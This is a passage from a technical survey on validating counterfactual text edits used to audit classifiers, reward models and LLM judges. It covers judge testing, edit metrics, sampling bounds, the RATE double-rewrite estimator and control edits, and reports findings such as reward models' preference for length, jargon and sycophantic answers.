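Wang and colleagues compared judges that were related to the generator in different ways. Some were the same model, some came from the same family, and some were "distilled" (they had the generator's architecture but had learned from a third model's outputs). The rest came from other families, with or without extra training on the task. For each relation, the study counted how often its judges came closest to the human flip rate and how often they were furthest from it. The ratio of closest to furthest was 2.17 for unrelated judges without extra training, 0.83 for distilled judges, and 0.54 for unrelated judges trained on the task.

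The table shows the percentage of edits that each labeller put in a new class, for edits that Llama3-70B wrote with one of the two methods.

| Labeller | Relation to the generator | News topic | Film sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 64.4 | 42.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama3-70B | Same model | 62.6 | 85.6 | 83.6 |
| Phi4-14B | Unrelated | 63.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-Large | Unrelated | 52.8 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
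| BERT | Unrelated, trained on the task | 46.2 | 79.2 | 68.6 |

BERT was by far the best of these judges on ordinary news articles, with an F1 score of 95 against 80 for Phi4, but its rate on edited articles was the furthest from the human rate. A classifier trained on a dataset may have learned the shortcuts that the edits break. Llama3-70B judged its own edits about as well as Phi4 did, so these rows give little support to the advice to avoid self-judging, which is based on the count over all generators and tasks.

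Even the best judge differed from human judgments by 22.78 points on average. The judges in the table overcounted flips in film sentiment and undercounted them in inference, so an auditor cannot correct the counts by adding the same constant for every task.

The human figures are shaky too. A rate of 64% from 45 edits has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the judges' rates come from a larger set of edits. Agreement between the annotators was moderate. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

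κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often two people agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Zero means chance and 1 means perfect agreement; these annotators reached 0.55. They also found that 100% of the inference edits had changed the label, for every generator and both methods, which is hard to believe given how often models fail at such edits. Wang and colleagues suspect that the words the generators inserted swayed them.

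Some edits have no correct label. When asked to turn a baseball report into business news, Llama3-70B wrote that the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals" and that his team had ended a losing streak "in the stock market". A vote between "sports" and "business" would not produce a correct label for this text, so it is better to leave it out of an audit.

### Testing the judge first

Researchers often check edits with the same model that generated them. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), one instance of Llama 3 70B rewrites transcripts of company calls, and another scores the original and the rewrite for qualities such as confidence and sentiment and flags invented figures. If the model applies an odd standard for what sounds confident, that standard will affect both the edit and its score.

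A better justification for using a judge is that it agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. *RFEval* (2026) makes this comparison for a judge that reads models' reasoning. Two people labeling which position the reasoning takes agreed with a kappa of 0.921, as did a person and the judge. For whether the reasoning identifies a flaw, kappa was 0.700 between two people and 0.703 between a person and the judge.

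Small judges can be much worse. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote pairs of responses, one designed to meet a given criterion and the other to violate it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. Qwen2.5-7B then judged each response separately. Its verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in 44.4%.

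An auditor can run a similar test by planting errors. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one qualifier in each of 80 passages, for example "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". Four judge models then judged whether the meaning was the same. They saw each change alone, then in a version where Gemma had rewritten all the surrounding sentences, and then in the same rewrite with a short checklist for checking every claim, qualification, negation, frequency word and causal statement. The table shows how often, in percent, they wrongly approved the altered passage.

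| Judge | Change alone | Change inside a rewrite | Same rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45 | 79 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16 | 78 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 | 23 | 0 |

Gemma was the most lenient judge and had also written the rewrites. Bias towards its own prose can't fully explain its leniency, though, because it approved 45% of the passages in which only the qualifier had changed. DeepSeek approved one rewrite while describing the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". It detected the error but classed it as too minor to reject the rewrite, which may be why a checklist that spells out the standard helped so much.

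If Gemma had screened the 50 bad edits in the opening example, about 40 would have passed without the checklist and 12 with it. Kaliutau could not measure how many sound paraphrases a stricter judge would reject, because the only acceptable edit in the test was a passage with a new heading. A reviewer who had not seen the verdicts also found a possible second shift in meaning in 20 of the 24 rewrites they checked.

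The judge should not see the original when it labels an edit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes a common failing called anchoring, in which a judge that has to predict a model's answer to an altered question repeats the answer to the original one. Labelling edits is a different task, but a labeller who knows the old label could easily make the same mistake. Sen and colleagues avoided this when they found ChatGPT's mislabelled edits, because they read each edit without its original.

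### Measuring the size of an edit

The standard measure of size is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. For word sequences a and b, a program fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of a and the first j words of b. It starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, then applies

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + 1[aᵢ ≠ bⱼ] }.

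Dividing the final distance by the number of words in the original makes texts of different lengths comparable.

A related measure is word overlap, which Kaliutau calculates as 2M/(L₁ + L₂), where M is the number of words in matching blocks and L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the two texts. It equals 1 for identical texts. With the planted sentence removed, the rewrites in that study had a median overlap of 0.19 with their originals, so almost every phrase was new.

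Neither number measures change in meaning. In the nine-word review "We went on Tuesday and the soup was cold", changing "Tuesday" to "Sunday" and inserting "not" before "cold" each give a distance of 1, or 0.11 of the length. The overlap is higher for the second edit, which removes the complaint (0.95), than for the first, which is harmless (0.89).

Embedding similarity is supposed to capture meaning better. A pretrained encoder turns each text into a list of numbers e(x), and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

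SS(x, x̃) = e(x) · e(x̃) / (‖e(x)‖ ‖e(x̃)‖).

In the iFlip experiments, Llama 3.3 70B's edits to the second sentence of an inference pair had an average similarity of 0.93 to the originals under combined feedback. Those edits were meant to change the logical relation between the sentences, so a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that the relation is preserved. Edits made with the same method to change the topic of a news article averaged 0.46. A fixed similarity threshold could therefore accept nearly all edits in the first task and reject nearly all in the second.

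The size of an edit is most useful for deciding which edits to read. If an instruction should have affected one sentence and half the text has changed, something has probably gone wrong. But smaller edits are not always better, because they can be incomplete. Removing every sign of gender from a biography may take thirty changes, and an edit that makes only three of them leaves most of the signs in place.

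### Measuring whether the text is natural

For fluency, researchers usually report perplexity. A language model reads the edit token by token, and the score is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ),

where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 40 equally likely tokens each time. Wang and colleagues used GPT-2 for this, as did Wu and colleagues in their filter for Polyjuice, which compared the probability of each edit with that of its original. The comparison matters because perplexity also depends on the subject and style. A perfectly ordinary message in Swahili would look bizarre to GPT-2, which learned from mostly English text.

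Average perplexity can also mislead, because perplexity has no upper limit and a few extreme scores can raise the average. When iFlip used OLMo2-7B to edit the first sentence of inference pairs, the edits' perplexity averaged 148 with written critiques and between 54 and 66 with every other kind of feedback. The higher average could mean that most of the edits were a little awkward or that a few were gibberish. Checking the median or the worst cases would distinguish the two.

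People and judge models can rate naturalness directly, but they may disagree widely. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, Ochieng, Thieme and colleagues (2025) used WhatsApp messages from health groups for young people in Nairobi, who mix English, Swahili and a local slang called Sheng. GPT-4 wrote three versions of each message with the opposite sentiment and picked the best one. Two versions of GPT-4 and six people then gave the edits yes-or-no ratings, with the people rating a sample of 50. The table shows the share of positive ratings.

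| Criterion | People | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Natural | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment clearly reversed | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Rest of the meaning preserved | 0.78 | 0.58 |

GPT-4 often translated slang into English or replaced it with standard Swahili, and its negative versions tended to be too harsh. People who read the edits noticed these problems. A classifier that responded to such a message might be responding to the standard Swahili rather than the sentiment.

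The judge was stricter than the people about preserving meaning, so it was not generous on every criterion. This criterion is hard to apply to an edit that reverses sentiment. To decide whether "I dislike your idea" preserves the rest of the meaning of "I like your idea", a rater has to decide what the rest includes, and the judge and the people may have interpreted this differently.

Judge models seem more dependable for ranking methods than for measuring how good the edits are. In the small iFlip user study, iFlip beat its two competitors both in people's scores and in the average scores of three judge models. But its lead in overall satisfaction, on a six-point scale, was at least 2.2 points in people's scores and only about 1.4 in the models' scores.

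### Looking for off-target changes

No edit to a text changes only one thing. Replacing "male" with "female" in a medical case also changes which words occur together and how common they are. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam questions, and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. So the realistic aim is to exclude other changes that could plausibly affect the output, and to allow for the rest when measuring the effect.

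Arcuschin and colleagues automated this check in their search for unverbalized biases. For each proposed feature, GPT-5.2 read up to 100 pairs of edited texts and rated how well each pair isolated the feature, from 1 (not a valid counterfactual) to 5 (clean isolation). They instructed it to accept any change that the feature directly entails, and to penalise only unrelated changes that could affect the decision. A feature passed if at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5.

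The filter removed 235 of 556 features, or 42%. It removed a much larger share for hiring (167 of 257) than for loans (39 of 191). Résumés are long and dense, so it is hard to restructure one without adding or losing qualifications.

| Feature in hiring | Acceptable pairs (%) | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns listed after the name | 100 | Nothing important |
| Willingness to relocate | 100 | Nothing important |
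| Prestigious school | 55 | Level of the degree |
| Wordy style | 48 | Amount of information |
| Longer résumé | 10 | Achievements and responsibilities |
| Older applicant | 0 | Experience and seniority |

Arcuschin and colleagues also checked the length edits by hand in 40 sampled résumés. The shortened versions were 35% shorter than the originals and had lost achievements and whole job descriptions. The lengthened versions were only 5% longer but described extra responsibilities. An employer could reasonably prefer the longer version, so these pairs cannot show a bias towards length itself.

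To validate the filter, one of the paper's authors rated 75 pairs on the same scale as GPT-5.2. Their ratings were within one point of each other 80% of the time and differed by 0.91 points on average. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the sample contained equal numbers of pairs from each of GPT-5.2's five ratings. A person who answered "3" every time would have been within one point 60% of the time, with an average difference of 1.2 points. A one-point difference can also decide whether a pair is acceptable, because the cutoff is between 3 and 4.

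A feature can also pass with up to a quarter of its pairs faulty. The formal loan application that also added a family to the text came from a feature that had passed. In another pair, which the judge assessed favorably, the applicant's income was $210,000 in one version and $90,000 in the other, while the ratio of debt to income stayed the same. The judge may have missed that the debts must then also differ by more than a factor of two. Only the auditor can decide whether that edit is clean, because it depends on whether the auditor meant to hold the ratio or the debts constant.

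In their audit of a reward model, Wang and colleagues ran four sanity checks on the edits behind their 17 candidate biases.

The first check was whether the rewriter had added the attribute. GPT-5-mini found it in at least 91.8% of the rewritten answers for 16 of the 17 candidates, and in 77.3% for the other, a preference for long bullet points. It also looked for the attribute in the original answers, which served as the versions without it. For one candidate, 33.1% of the originals already contained the attribute, praise for vigilance as "responsible skepticism". Pairs in which both answers have the attribute contain little or no contrast, so they pull the estimated effect towards zero.

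They then compared the three rewriters. If an effect comes from the attribute, it should not depend much on which rewriter made the edit. Across 4,320 answers, the changes in reward from any two rewriters had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53, which means they shared little more than a quarter of their variation (the correlation squared). The rest depends on how each rewriter carried out the instruction. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, though averages over many answers can still agree.

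In the third check, GPT-5-mini graded the pairs on a ten-point scale for whether they differed only in the attribute, and the vast majority scored 9 or 10. In the fourth, a language model guessed the attribute from sample pairs and was nearly always right. This is a good test because the model isn't told what to look for, but it would still miss a subtle side effect that always accompanies an obvious attribute. No person took part in any of the four checks, and GPT-5-mini was also one of the three rewriters, so some of its high grades were for its own rewrites.

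People can judge whole pairs in a similar way. For their simulated applications and interviews, Toker and colleagues asked 13 graduates how plausible it was that the same person had written the second text in a parallel world where one fact was different. The average over 312 ratings was 4.44 out of 5. These ratings test realism and consistency together, but a high score doesn't rule out a small extra change that a classifier might rely on.

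### Rules instead of rewriters

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by not using a generative model. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rule-based edits to find which answers a reward model scores highly for superficial reasons. The rules strip headings and bullet points, delete repeated sentences and filler, or replace confident stock phrases with neutral ones. A program then discards any edit that is empty, identical to the original, or shares too few tokens with it. The minimum overlap is 0.55 for ordinary answers, 0.75 for code and 0.85 for mathematics. Edits to code and mathematics must also keep every number. If no edit passes, the method treats the answer as showing no sensitivity.

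These checks take little compute, give the same result every time, and have clear guarantees, but they guarantee little about meaning. Deleting "not" from a twenty-word sentence can reverse its meaning while keeping 95% of the words and all the numbers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may still remove useful information or leave some of the superficial cue behind. Rules also work only for features that a program can find, such as formatting, and no simple rule will turn a hesitant answer into a confident one.

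### Reading a random sample

Automatic checks reduce the number of bad edits, and checking a sample by hand shows roughly how many are left. The sample has to be drawn at random from the edits that passed the automatic checks. Suppose a person reads 100 of the 500 edits in the opening example and finds that 10 have the wrong label. The 95% confidence interval for the share of bad edits runs from about 5% to 18%. If the classifier changed its output on 10% of the edits, bad edits could account for all of those changes. If it changed its output on 30%, then even if 18% of the edits are bad, at least 30 − 18 = 12% were valid and still changed the output, which is evidence that the classifier relies on what was edited.

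A set of edits can contain errors even if a sample from it has none. If a sample of n edits has no errors, the upper limit u on the error rate at 95% confidence solves (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, which makes u roughly 3/n. The limit is 9.5% for a sample of 30 edits, 3% for 100, and 1% for 300. Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of their filtered edits and found six changed labels, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

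Reading every edit that produced an unexpected output is also worthwhile. For edits meant to preserve the label, these are the ones that changed the output, and the example has only 50 of them. Reading them removes the false alarms but misses edits that changed the correct label and not the output. To catch those, the reader also needs to check some edits that left the output unchanged. Mixing the two groups and hiding the outputs keeps the reader from judging the edits in a way that favors or penalizes the model.

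Checking edits to short texts takes little work. Polyjuice's crowd workers took about ten seconds per edit, and at that rate 100 edits take about 17 minutes. Rewriting each text twice can make the remaining faults less harmful, because side effects tend to cancel, but it does not correct a wrong label.

### Hand-made edits fail too

Edits written by people also need checking, even though the writer knows what changed and what the new label is. Kaushik's team rejected about 2% of the revised film reviews and 9% of the inference data, and some of the published reviews contained complaints left over from the originals.

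Swaps designed by researchers also need checking. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, changes a patient's gender and first name and keeps the symptoms, vital signs and history. The researchers left 22 cases out of the comparison because the swap would have produced a medical impossibility, such as a pregnant man or a woman with a testicular complaint. Because the main swap changes both gender and name, they also made versions that changed only one of them.

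Unlike a writer's slip, a mistake in a rule or template appears in every edit that the rule or template produces. It therefore does more damage, but a person who reads a few examples is likely to spot it and can correct all the edits at once. A rewriter's mistakes vary from text to text, so checking for them requires larger samples.

### An order for the checks

Checks that take little effort should come first. The auditor should not use the audited model's outputs until the edits are final, because they may otherwise keep the edits that give the expected result.

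1. Write down what the correct label should be after the edit, and which other features must stay fixed. If income changes, decide whether the debts or the ratio should stay the same.
2. Use simple programs to discard empty and unchanged texts, confirm that the target attribute appeared or disappeared where a program can detect it, and compare numbers and names with the original.
3. Sort the edits by edit distance and by the change in perplexity, and read the extremes. Fix the instruction if the same fault keeps turning up.
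4. Choose a judge from a different family than the generator, and test it on planted errors and on sound paraphrases. Have it label each edit without seeing the original, then show it both texts with a checklist and ask about off-target changes.
5. Have people who know the subject label a random sample of at least 100 of the surviving edits without seeing the judge's verdicts. Drop the ones they cannot decide, and calculate the upper limit on the share of bad edits.
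6. Run the audited model. Read all the surprising results, mixed with some unsurprising ones, before counting any of them as the model's errors.

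## Measuring an effect when the edits are imperfect

Edits that pass every check still change more than the target attribute. A rewriter that makes a review more positive will usually correct its spelling too, and few judges would reject the result for that. But if a reward model gives higher scores to correct spelling, the auditor will attribute the whole rise in score to the positive tone. Discarding more edits doesn't help when nearly all of them have the same side effect. The auditor can instead keep the edits and remove the influence of the side effects from the measurement.

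### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues start by defining the error. Let y be an answer and y(w) its perfect counterfactual, which has the value w for the target attribute and otherwise matches y. Let Re(y, w) be what the rewriter actually writes. The rewrite error is the difference in reward between the two:

ε_w = R(Re(y, w)) − R(y(w)).

Nobody can calculate this error for a given answer, because nobody has y(w). The obvious procedure is to compare each original with its rewrite. Only the rewrite contains an error, so nothing cancels it. The result is the true effect plus ε₁ for an answer that starts without the attribute, and the true effect minus ε₀ for one that starts with it.

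RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) compares the scores of two rewrites, rather than comparing a rewrite with the original. The rewriter changes the attribute to produce the first rewrite, then changes it back to produce the second. Because both texts have been through the rewriter, both have side effects of rewriting such as corrected spelling.

In an invented example, a reward model gives 2 points for a positive tone and 1 point for having no typos. All the originals have typos, and the rewriter always fixes them.

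| Original | Its reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without positive tone | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 0 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| With positive tone | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

The correct effect of a positive tone is 2, but a single rewrite gives 3 for originals that lack the tone and 1 for those that have it. If the two groups are equal in size, the errors cancel and the average is correct. If 80% of the originals lack a positive tone, the average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, while RATE gives 2 for any mix of the two groups.

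With n₁ answers that start with the attribute and n₀ that start without it, the estimators are:

- for answers that start with it, τ₁ = (1/n₁) Σ [R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))]
- for answers that start without it, τ₀ = (1/n₀) Σ [R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))]
- for all answers, τ = (n₁τ₁ + n₀τ₀) / (n₁ + n₀).

The last one estimates the average effect. The other two are worth reporting separately because the effects themselves can differ. For example, adding warmth to a cold answer may change a reward model's score more than removing it from a warm one.

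With RATE, the auditor also doesn't have to list side effects in advance. Gat and colleagues tell the rewriter which features to hold fixed, but this works only for features someone has thought of. In the example, RATE removes the effect of the typos even if nobody has noticed them.

### When the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct under two assumptions. They divide the properties of a text into the target attribute W, properties Z that the rewriter never changes (such as the topic), and properties ξ that it may change (such as spelling).

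One assumption is that the errors don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter may fix typos always or only sometimes, but it must be equally likely to fix them when it makes a text positive and when it makes one negative. The other is that the errors add to the reward without interacting with anything else, so that R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ). The expected difference between the two rewrites is then

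[R₁(1, Z) + E R₂(ξ)] − [R₁(0, Z) + E R₂(ξ)] = R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z),

which is the true effect. Reber and colleagues offer these as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can in principle give a correct answer. Real rewriters may not meet them.

Suppose the rewriter adds an enthusiastic sentence when it makes a text positive and removes that sentence when it makes the text negative, and the reward model gives 0.5 points for the extra length. Positive rewrites now score 3.5 and negative ones 1, so RATE gives 2.5 instead of 2, and a larger sample won't remove the extra 0.5. The added length could be considered part of the tone, since enthusiasm takes words, so the auditor has to decide whether to count it before measuring the effect.

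The other assumption fails if, say, all the originals have typos and tone changes the score by 2 points in clean text but only 1 point in text with typos. The effect of tone on the originals is then 1 point, but RATE compares two clean texts and gives 2. It measures the effect in the rewriter's prose, which may differ from the effect in the originals.

The proof assumes that the second rewrite makes the same kind of errors as the first, but a rewriter might polish a text a little more each time. If the extra polish adds 0.2 points to every second rewrite, RATE gives 1.8 for texts that start without a positive tone and 2.2 for texts that start with one. This error is much smaller than the error from a single rewrite, but it also depends on the mix of the two kinds of text.

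### Experiments with RATE

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on the film reviews after adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. The vowel itself should have no effect on the score. One review that began with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for the vowel, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

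In another experiment, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be close to zero. Using about 9,100 film reviews, they raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowered the share for negative reviews from 50% to zero. The estimate from the naive comparison of long and short reviews changed a lot. The RATE estimate stayed flat, and the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but became slightly more negative. One rewrite was nearly good enough here, probably because tidier prose has little effect on a sentiment score.

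They also measured the effect of helpfulness on a reward model called ArmoRM, using 5,148 answers and increasing the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The true effect is unknown, but it should not depend on the mixture of answers. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed roughly constant, with RATE's varying less. In these experiments, they did not deliberately introduce errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite, which is the kind that RATE cannot remove.

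Reber and colleagues also publish the ArmoRM scores of eight randomly sampled answers to forum questions. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to be longer or shorter, then rewrote it again to reverse the change. On average, the estimated effect of length was larger with a single rewrite than with RATE for both short and long answers, and the gap was wider for the short ones.

| Originals | Effect of length, single rewrite | Effect of length, RATE |
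|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Four long answers | 0.009 | 0.000 |

One of the short answers, about the history of shooting games, was carelessly written in lower case. Its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155 when GPT-4o lengthened it, but fell only to 0.147 when GPT-4o shortened it again, so most of the gain came from tidying the text. Eight answers are far too few to measure an effect, but they show how there can seem to be a length bias when there is little or none.

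RATE also changed a comparison between two real reward models. NCSOFT had designed its model to correct several suspected biases in an earlier one, including a preference for length. The improvement on length was smaller when measured with RATE than with the naive method, and the RATE results indicate that the new model may have begun to penalise complexity.

Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60, or a quarter of a cent per review. The second pass also provides a check on the rewriter. If the rewrites changed only the target attribute, the second rewrites would have the same distribution of scores as the originals, but in a test on sentiment the distributions differed.

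Rewriting twice cannot fix the problem when an attribute makes no sense for the text. For example, when an answer was a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o tried to make it negative by asking whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". It also tended to answer questions instead of rewriting them until the researchers told it not to.

### Five biases compared with human preferences

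In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used double rewriting to compare models' preferences with people's. They studied length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Three people, four reward models and three language-model judges then chose between the two rewrites of each answer.

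For each feature, the study reports skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's. The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4%. They preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people.

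A high skew is not necessarily a fault, because people may share it. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but people chose it about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. Miscalibration for jargon exceeded 50%. Two judges choosing independently at the observed jargon rates, 47.5% and 20.9%, would disagree about 48% of the time, so the models' choices contained no useful information about which jargon people would accept. On sycophancy, people chose the flattering version in about half of pairs, the reward models somewhat less often, and the language models acting as judges in roughly 75% to 85%.

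The human verdicts are also noisy. The published agreement rates imply that all three people agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs but only about 16% of the length pairs, leaving out ties and three-way splits. Random errors in the majority verdict push miscalibration towards 50% whatever the model does, so the results for length are the least reliable.

Some of the instructions also fit poorly with RATE's assumption about direction. The two for length are opposites, asking for a longer or shorter answer with nothing else changed, but the two for jargon ask for advanced terminology and for language that a non-expert can easily understand. The second rewrite may therefore be simpler than the original answer, in which case the comparison mixes a liking for jargon with a dislike of simplicity. The published instruction for removing structure is identical to the one for removing flattery,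 presumably because of a copying error. Since people and models judged the same pairs, these problems cast more doubt on the cause of a disagreement between them than on its existence.

Bharadwaj and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training data shared by all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people preferred the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. They then retrained the models on examples in which GPT-4o had added a feature to an answer that people had rejected. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was clear only for vagueness (22.7 points, 95% interval 9.4 to 36.0) and jargon (17.0 points, 95% interval 2.9 to 31.1). The intervals for the other three features include zero.

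An auditor should remeasure every feature after correcting for one. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to become entangled with a correction for length.

### Agreement between rewriters

Rewriting twice removes the errors that a rewriter makes in both directions, but one rewriter may also carry out a particular instruction in its own odd way. In their search for reward-model biases, Wang and colleagues guarded against this by testing each candidate with rewriters from three companies and requiring an effect with at least two of them. Their test puts the three p-values in order, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃, and calculates

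p = 2p₂.

This ignores the most favourable result. They multiplied p by 17, the number of candidates, and required the product to be below 0.01, so the second-smallest p-value had to be below about 0.0003. The table shows the change in reward for five candidates.

| Attribute | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long bullet points | 6.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 | Fails |
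| Claim to have searched for news | 2.68 | 0.19 | 0.67 | Fails |
| Terms from cognitive psychology | 2.22 | 0.42 | 0.24 | Fails |
| Encouragement to document evidence for a conspiracy theory | 1.73 | 2.08 | −0.17 | Passes |
| Advice to see a mental health professional | 2.80 | 3.20 | 2.46 | Passes |

Long bullet points raise the reward by 2.5 on average, so a test on the pooled results might well have accepted them, even though nearly all of the effect comes from one rewriter. In all three failures that rewriter is GPT-5-mini, probably because Wang and colleagues used only GPT-5-mini during the search, to save money, and so the search favoured attributes that happened to score well when GPT-5-mini made the edits. In the final test, its edits had the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates. A fair confirmation needs new rewriters as well as new questions.

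Agreement between rewriters is weaker evidence when they all share a side effect. Wang and colleagues mostly used the original answer as the version without the attribute, so their design doesn't cancel shared errors as RATE does. One original answer was "I can't help with that." Adding advice to see a professional made it more than three times as long, and any rewriter would have done much the same. The reward model may score the answer higher because of the advice, or it may score any longer, softer refusal higher. RATE could not separate these two explanations either, because removing the advice also removes the sentence that makes the refusal longer and softer.

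### Control edits

An auditor could settle that question by adding a different sentence of the same length and measuring how much the reward rises. This control edit resembles the real edit but changes something that should not matter. The estimate is the effect of the real edit minus the effect of the control.

Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, applied this to systems in which one language model rewrites retrieved documents and a smaller one answers a question from the result. Rewriting improves the answers, and they suspected the gain came mostly from the rewritten text stating the answer outright. They replaced the answer in the text with a placeholder and, as a control, replaced the same number of words elsewhere. In one system, hiding the answer lowered the smaller model's score by 40.7 points, and hiding other words lowered it by about 12.5.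 Subtracting the control leaves a corrected effect of 28.2 points, so almost a third of the raw drop came from damaging the text rather than from removing the answer. Across twelve tests, the corrected effect ranged from 28 to 64 points.

The placeholder also affected the results. On one dataset, with the usual mask symbol in place of the answer, the smaller model still did 4.1 points better than with the unedited documents, which suggests that rewriting helps in ways other than including the answer. With four other placeholders, including the word "thing", it did 3.3 to 7.8 points worse. Subtracting the control largely avoids this problem, because the same placeholder appears in both texts.

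For edits that replace words, a paraphrase can serve as the control, as it did when Yang and colleagues swapped patients' gender. The paraphrase has to change about the same share of tokens as the real edit. On two questions about medical triage, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens flipped 5% to 6% of a small Llama model's answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 13% to 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore had a language model retry each paraphrase, up to 50 times, until the share of changed tokens was within half a percentage point of the target.

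With this control they re-examined a medical dataset on which earlier researchers had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Only five of 120 tests remained significant, and all five involved colourful language and the smaller of two models. Repeating the same prompt to measure the model's randomness was not an adequate substitute for the control. When repeated prompts were the baseline, 14 of 24 comparisons showed an effect, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when paraphrases were the baseline.

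A test this strict might hide real effects. Yang and colleagues checked for this by swapping the patient's gender and then asking whether the patient was male. The two models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far more often than under paraphrase. They also found a weaker effect in a model that classified biographies as describing a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher than under paraphrase.

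Flip rates miss such effects partly because they ignore direction. Suppose a paraphrase flips 15% of a model's decisions, half in each direction, while a gender swap flips 15%, all in favour of men. The flip rates are equal, but only the swap changes the average decision. Yang and colleagues' null results on gender therefore don't rule out a small, consistent bias, especially with only 100 patient descriptions in the main experiment. Comparing average signed changes in the model's score is a better test for such a bias.

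A paraphrase that changes the meaning makes the control effect too large and the test too strict. *Say It Another Way* (2025) proposes checking that each paraphrase follows its instruction, keeps the meaning and resembles what real users write.

*VoirDire* (2026) uses pairs of rewrites to find the part of judge models' scores that responds to irrelevant attributes. It proves that faulty rewrites left after all the checks can distort this part by at most 2ρ/λ, where ρ limits the total contribution of the faults and λ is the strength of the weakest genuine effect. A given number of bad edits therefore does less harm when the effects are strong.

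### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Some attributes are too entangled with the content for any usable edit. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, compare existing texts with and without an attribute, and adjust statistically for everything else in them. A summary of the text, such as a language model's embedding, stands in for "everything else". Whatever the summary omits can bias the estimate, by at most

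σν · C_Y · C_D.

σ is large when the summary predicts the outcome badly, and ν is large when texts with the attribute rarely resemble texts without it. The analyst has to guess C_Y and C_D, which describe how strongly the omitted features relate to the outcome and to the attribute. If the estimate is 0.4 and σν is 2, the omitted features can't reverse the estimate's sign as long as C_Y · C_D is below 0.2. A more detailed summary usually lowers σ but raises ν, because with enough detail every text is unique.

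Effect estimates from generated texts still need adjustment. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found significant bias in naive estimates from such texts in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, and reduced it by statistically removing the influence of the other features.

### Safeguards for edits written by people

Control edits work just as well for hand-made edits. Yang and colleagues' gender swap replaces only gendered words, and Li and colleagues' deletions follow a fixed rule. In a résumé audit, the natural control is to replace a name with another from the same group and count how often the decision changes. Using many names for each group, or several editors for each text, serves the same purpose as using several rewriters.

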